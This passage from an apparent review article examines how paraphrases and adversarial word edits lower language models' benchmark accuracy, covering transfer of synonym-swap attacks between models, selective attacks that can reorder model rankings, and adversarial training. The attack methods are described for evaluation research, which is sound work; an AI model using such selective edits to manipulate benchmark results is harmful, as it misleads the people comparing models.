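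Even careful rewording can change a question's meaning over many rounds. One search began with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and reached "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The answer is still teosinte, but the new question omits the clue "wild". SECA's judge also passed many rewordings that human annotators rejected, so some of the added failures may come from questions whose meaning had changed.

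Liang and colleagues found that SECA's questions were longer than the originals and used more varied words, and they suggest that this obscures the point of the question. But a language model asked for creative rewordings may produce longer ones whether or not they are harmful. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) more usefully compares harmful and harmless paraphrases from the same generator. With a small Qwen model as the target, the two groups were very similar in length and grammatical complexity, so length alone is unlikely to explain the failures.

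### Small edits and large ones

Wu and Liu (2025), in *AutoEvoEval*, measured 22 kinds of edit separately. DeepSeek-V3 made the edits that needed a language model, and simple rules made the rest. The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, on MMLU questions about history, mathematics, medicine and psychology. The table gives average changes in accuracy for some of the edits:

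| Edit | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the question with the same meaning | −1.3 |
| Rewrite the answer options with the same meaning | −4.5 |
| Shorten the question | −6.6 |
| Translate the question between English and Chinese | −8.1 |
| Insert random characters | −11.1 |
| Replace the correct option with "none of the above" | −30.7 |
| Reverse the question's logic | −43.8 |
| Add supporting information to the options | +9.3 |

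Scores fell by an average of 7.3 points across all 22 edits, but this average does not measure the effect of rewording well, because many of the edits do something other than reword the question. The largest fall may also be largely due to the scoring. If a question has one correct option out of four, the reversed question has three. Wu and Liu give 0.3 of a mark to a reply that names only some of the correct options, so a model that names just one of the three loses most of the mark.

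The averages also hide changes that cancel out. After plain rewriting, GPT-4 got 9 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, yet its accuracy on the history questions fell by only 0.4 points. Wu and Liu don't report how often answers change when the same question is repeated without rewording, so some of these changes may be random.

They also combined edits and concluded that the combination often lowers scores by more than the sum of the separate effects. Their figures support this for only two of the five pairs they tested. Adding irrelevant options and then shuffling the order lowered scores by 9.5 points, while the separate effects of the two edits sum to 6.8. Adding plausible wrong options twice lowered scores by 7.9 points, only slightly more than doing it once.

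Longer chains of edits lowered accuracy more. A chain of five rule-based edits, including new option labels and the "none of the above" replacement, lowered accuracy on the history questions by 53 points. A chain of five edits by a language model lowered it by 29 points, but the exact steps in that chain are unclear because the text lists plain rewriting as one of them, while the table lists reversal.

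More recent studies also found that ordinary paraphrases have little effect on average. *OmniCoT* (2026) rewrote 6,175 questions about panoramic images with synonymous expressions, making two versions of each. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and none of the six models tested changed by more than 1.5. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse stored information about a user. Paraphrasing 50 of its test cases moved Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one task from 36 to 34 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68 to 76, a difference of only four cases.

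Results from Brittlebench, another 2026 benchmark, are less reassuring. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's meaning-preserving changes to prompts lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 12 per cent and changed the ranking in most comparisons. The 12 per cent is a maximum, so the average change could still be near zero. A very small change in accuracy can also alter the ranking if two models have similar scores.

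Synonym swaps chosen without regard to a model's answers therefore usually have little effect on strong models. Larger edits have more effect, especially those that rearrange the options or add material to a document. However, none of these studies used a leading model's answers to guide a search for single-word swaps, so rare harmful swaps may still exist. None tested the strongest models of late 2026 either.

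### Reasoning and size

Reasoning clearly protected against one of Wu and Liu's chains of edits. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, lost 7 points after the five rule-based edits, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, lost 45 and GPT-4 lost 68. Those edits scrambled the format of the question, and a reasoning model can presumably restore the order. After the five edits by a language model, the two DeepSeek models each lost 28 points.

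*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found no reliable benefit from reasoning on a different task, in which models watch a robot and score how well it followed an instruction. Rewording the instruction should leave the score unchanged. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model more sensitive. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. These results may not carry over to factual questions, where each answer is right or wrong.

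Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, also report cases in which a larger model lost more accuracy than smaller models in the same family. But in that experiment the search always targeted the largest model in the group. A fair comparison would run a separate search against each model, with the same limits on edits and queries.

### Transfer between models

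Dubrovsky and colleagues provide more useful evidence on whether variants that break one model break others. They used BAE, an attack that takes replacement words from a masked language model, on 285 MMLU questions. A greedy search used one model's probabilities to choose edits to the question or the instruction, and two other models then answered the same variants. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

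| Model the search targeted | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12 | −6 | −5 |
| Qwen2-7B | −8 | −22 | −9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 | −5 | −16 |

The targeted model lost 17 points on average and the other models lost 6.5, so about two fifths of the effect transferred. Some of that shared loss may come from faulty variants, because every competent model will appear to fail if an edit changes the correct answer. This is a real possibility with BAE, since people mislabelled almost half of its altered reviews in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

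Dubrovsky and colleagues also tried to stop the effect from transferring to other models by accepting an edit only if those models still answered correctly. A search against Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy by 13 points, left Qwen2-7B's unchanged and raised Llama-3.1-8B's by two. A search against Qwen2-7B lowered its accuracy from 74 to 47 per cent, below Mistral-7B's 51. Someone who controls the wording of a benchmark could therefore change which model appears better.

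The other models' scores stayed steady partly because the search used those models to choose the edits. Testing the variants on a model that was not used in the search would show whether the weakness is specific to the target.

Paraphrases of the whole question were less selective at first. With the paraphrases most harmful to the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, the target lost 6 points and the other two models lost 4 and 5. Dubrovsky and colleagues then trained the paraphrasing model to prefer wordings that hurt only the target. After two rounds, the target lost 9 points and the others lost 1 and 4. When they relaxed the requirement that the other models keep their answers, the paraphrases often lost the original meaning.

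Some of the edits may have disrupted the answer format rather than the model's understanding of the question. One edit changed the prompt's final "Answer:" to "note". The models could produce only one token, and any reply without an option letter counted as wrong, so a model that began writing a note would fail even if it could have answered the question.

All these models had at most 8 billion parameters. Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether HARDEN's cases are also difficult for other models, so this is still unknown for larger rewordings and stronger systems.

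### Missing knowledge, reliance on wording or a changed question

A changed answer can mean that the model was never sure of the fact. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, tested for this by replacing one wrong option with another drug or disease name, from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases. They left the question and the correct answer unchanged, so a model that knows the correct answer well should still choose it.

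With a single random replacement in US medical exam questions, the attack succeeded about 9 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5. Choosing names by their distance from the correct answer in an embedding raised this to about 11 per cent. The choice mattered more for some other models. For a medical version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, success on disease questions rose from 9.5 to 18.5 per cent when the search favoured names close to the correct answer. The attack worked on this model even though it answered 77 per cent of the original disease questions correctly.

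Xian and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most random variation as an explanation for changed answers. A model that abandons a correct answer because one wrong option was replaced with another may have originally chosen that answer by elimination. However, the replacement rules exclude only the correct answer, so a randomly chosen drug could also be a suitable treatment, which would give the new question two correct options.

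A model can also score lower because of wording even when it has learned the relevant facts. Janeiro and colleagues trained models on the same documents in English and in Spanish translation, so both could learn the same facts. They then used a common scoring method that picks the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On a set of school science questions, the smaller English model scored 71.6 per cent and its Spanish counterpart 66.3. When the models wrote the answers themselves, they scored 33.1 and 33.2.

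The difference therefore seems to come from how well the options' wording matches the training text. Janeiro and colleagues propose giving each option up to six wordings and scoring it by the most probable one. This method reduced the gaps between the matched models to less than one point. They found a similar sensitivity in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

In one of their tests, using the most probable wording of the correct answer while leaving the wrong options unchanged raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points. This overstates the improvement because the correct answer gets several chances to be chosen and each wrong option gets only one. A model choosing at random among six wordings of the correct answer and three wrong options would be right 67 per cent of the time. The advantage is smaller with real paraphrases, because their probabilities are related, but it remains.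 Giving only the wrong options several wordings lowered accuracy by about as much, which fits this explanation. The proposed method is fairer because it treats all the options alike.

A tester can use the same idea to interpret a single changed answer. Suppose a model answers "Watson" to the original golf question and "Nicklaus" to a variant. The tester should first check that Watson is still the only correct answer to the variant, and then ask about the 1982 winner in several unrelated wordings, repeating each one. If the model answers "Watson" nearly every time, it has learned the fact and the variant's wording caused the error. If the answers vary, the model probably hasn't learned the fact reliably, and its original correct answer may have been luck.

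### Training on variants

Testers who find a weakness may want to remove it by training the model on the variants. Alzantot and colleagues tried this with their genetic attack in 2018 and found that it did not make the model more robust. Ivgi and Berant had more success in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021). They point out that earlier work usually generated harmful variants once, against a finished model, and then retrained the model on them. The retrained model could have new weaknesses that those variants didn't cover.

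The main alternative generates new variants at every training step, so the search adapts as the model changes. It uses best-first search to find harmful synonym swaps, and can return to an earlier choice if the current one is unproductive. A much simpler method, also tested, adds random synonym variants to the training data without using the model to choose them.

The table shows robust accuracy, the share of examples on which the model is right and two separate searches find no variant that makes it fail:

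| Training method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| 12 random variants per example | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| Harmful variants, generated once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Harmful variants, generated throughout | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% |

Training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the original examples. It also helped against a type of search it had not used, Ivgi and Berant's own version of the 2018 genetic attack. Robust accuracy against that attack rose from 54.1 to 81.9 per cent on long reviews and from 52.0 to 70.3 per cent on yes/no questions. However, all the attacks used the same synonyms and limits, so these results do not show whether training protects against new kinds of rewording.

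Generating variants throughout training made it about 270 times slower on long reviews and 216 times slower on yes/no questions. Random variants made it only 12 or 13 times slower and gave a large part of the benefit. On long reviews, they also did better than harmful variants generated only once, and on yes/no questions they did slightly better. Random variants are therefore the sensible starting point for a tester who wants to improve a model.

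Ivgi and Berant used BERT and a related model, both far smaller than current systems. In the yes/no task they changed only the accompanying passage, and they left unchanged any noun, verb or adjective that also appeared in the question. Even so, people answered 83.5 per cent of the variants found by the search correctly, against 89 per cent of the originals, which suggests that a few had lost their original meaning.

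Faulty variants do more lasting harm in training than in a test. If the training data pair "Which player won the US Open in 1982?" with "Tom Watson" as the only answer, the model learns to ignore the difference between a golfer and a tennis player. It may then answer reworded questions more consistently, but also miss changes in wording that change the correct answer. Anyone who trains on variants should therefore also test the model on questions with small edits that require a different answer.
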